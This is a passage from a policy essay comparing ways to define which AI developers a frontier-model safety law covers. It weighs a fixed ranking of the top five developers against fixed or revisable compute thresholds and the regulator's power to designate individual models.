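This procedure causes problems at fifth place. Suppose Willow is fifth and Spruce finishes a better model in May. On 1 July Spruce joins the list with no chance to plan for it, and Willow leaves, although Willow's model is as dangerous as it was in June. If Willow instead scored 151 on the agency's scale and Spruce 150, with an error of two points either way, measurement error could determine which company has the legal duties. The agency could reduce the switching by keeping each developer on the list for at least two years, but the list would then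 sometimes have more than five names.

A fixed number of places does have one useful effect on lobbying, because it gives developers opposing interests. Under a compute threshold, developers just below the line all benefit if it stays where it is. With a ranking, one company can leave the top four only if another takes its place. Willow and Spruce would each have good reason to investigate whether the other had concealed a strong model, as rival carriers investigated each other in telecoms reviews. This check would be weaker between two developers that are both safely in the top four.

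The companies could also understate their models' abilities in the tests, or delay a model's release until the list was complete. Covering internal models helps against this delay, but only if the agency knows those models exist.

The most serious objection to this procedure is that rank doesn't directly measure danger. If training methods spread and 15 developers could each build a model capable of serious cyberattacks, ten of them would be outside the law. The law would still cover five companies even if progress made the leading models safe. A developer could also argue that the law unconstitutionally singles out a few speakers, as newspapers argued against Minnesota's tax. Rank suits duties meant to show officials what is coming, such as early notice of new capabilities, better than duties meant to contain every dangerous model.

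### The case for leaving the line alone

A legislature could also choose not to give anyone the power to revise the threshold. Developers would know years in advance whether the law covered a training run. California, New York and Illinois would keep the same number, and companies would have no yearly review to lobby. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a critique of compute thresholds by the AI developer Cohere, accepts that outsiders can verify compute and that developers can use it to compare models early in development.

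The more serious argument is that a law covering four developers could grow to cover forty through small changes that legislators never voted for. Officials will be most tempted to move a threshold just after a frightening incident, when they know least about what happened and have most to gain from acting. The purpose clause that Arnold and Bernardo recommend is meant to prevent such expansion, but someone who distrusts regulators might object that the regulator would be the one interpreting it.

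The Reason Foundation argues for a narrow law on slightly different grounds. It says SB 53 leaves room for experiment while the state learns what the risks are, because the law requires disclosure and incident reports instead of approval before release. The foundation also warns that state definitions are diverging. A Michigan bill, for example, does not use compute as a criterion and covers companies that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. The foundation still wants California to keep updating its definition of the frontier.

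A fixed compute threshold exempts increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient. Oak's model took 4 × 10^26 operations in January 2026. If the compute needed to match it halves every nine months, a developer could do so without crossing 10^26 by July 2027. If it halves every 16 months, that date moves to September 2028. The law would then exempt new models as capable as the best one it covered at the start. It would still be easy to obey, but its narrow scope would no longer have much to do with risk.

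Supporters of a fixed threshold could partly answer this objection by letting a regulator designate individual models below it, as the EU does. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the idea to ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. The Commission could designate ESM3 based on its other properties, including the unusual kind of data it takes in and produces, without changing the rule for anyone else.

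In the test case, a regulator with this power could have designated Rowan's model in the weeks after the break-in. The power would have been less useful against a developer that kept quiet. It would also let the regulator extend the law one company at a time, so people who want a fixed threshold because they distrust regulators might not prefer it to the band.
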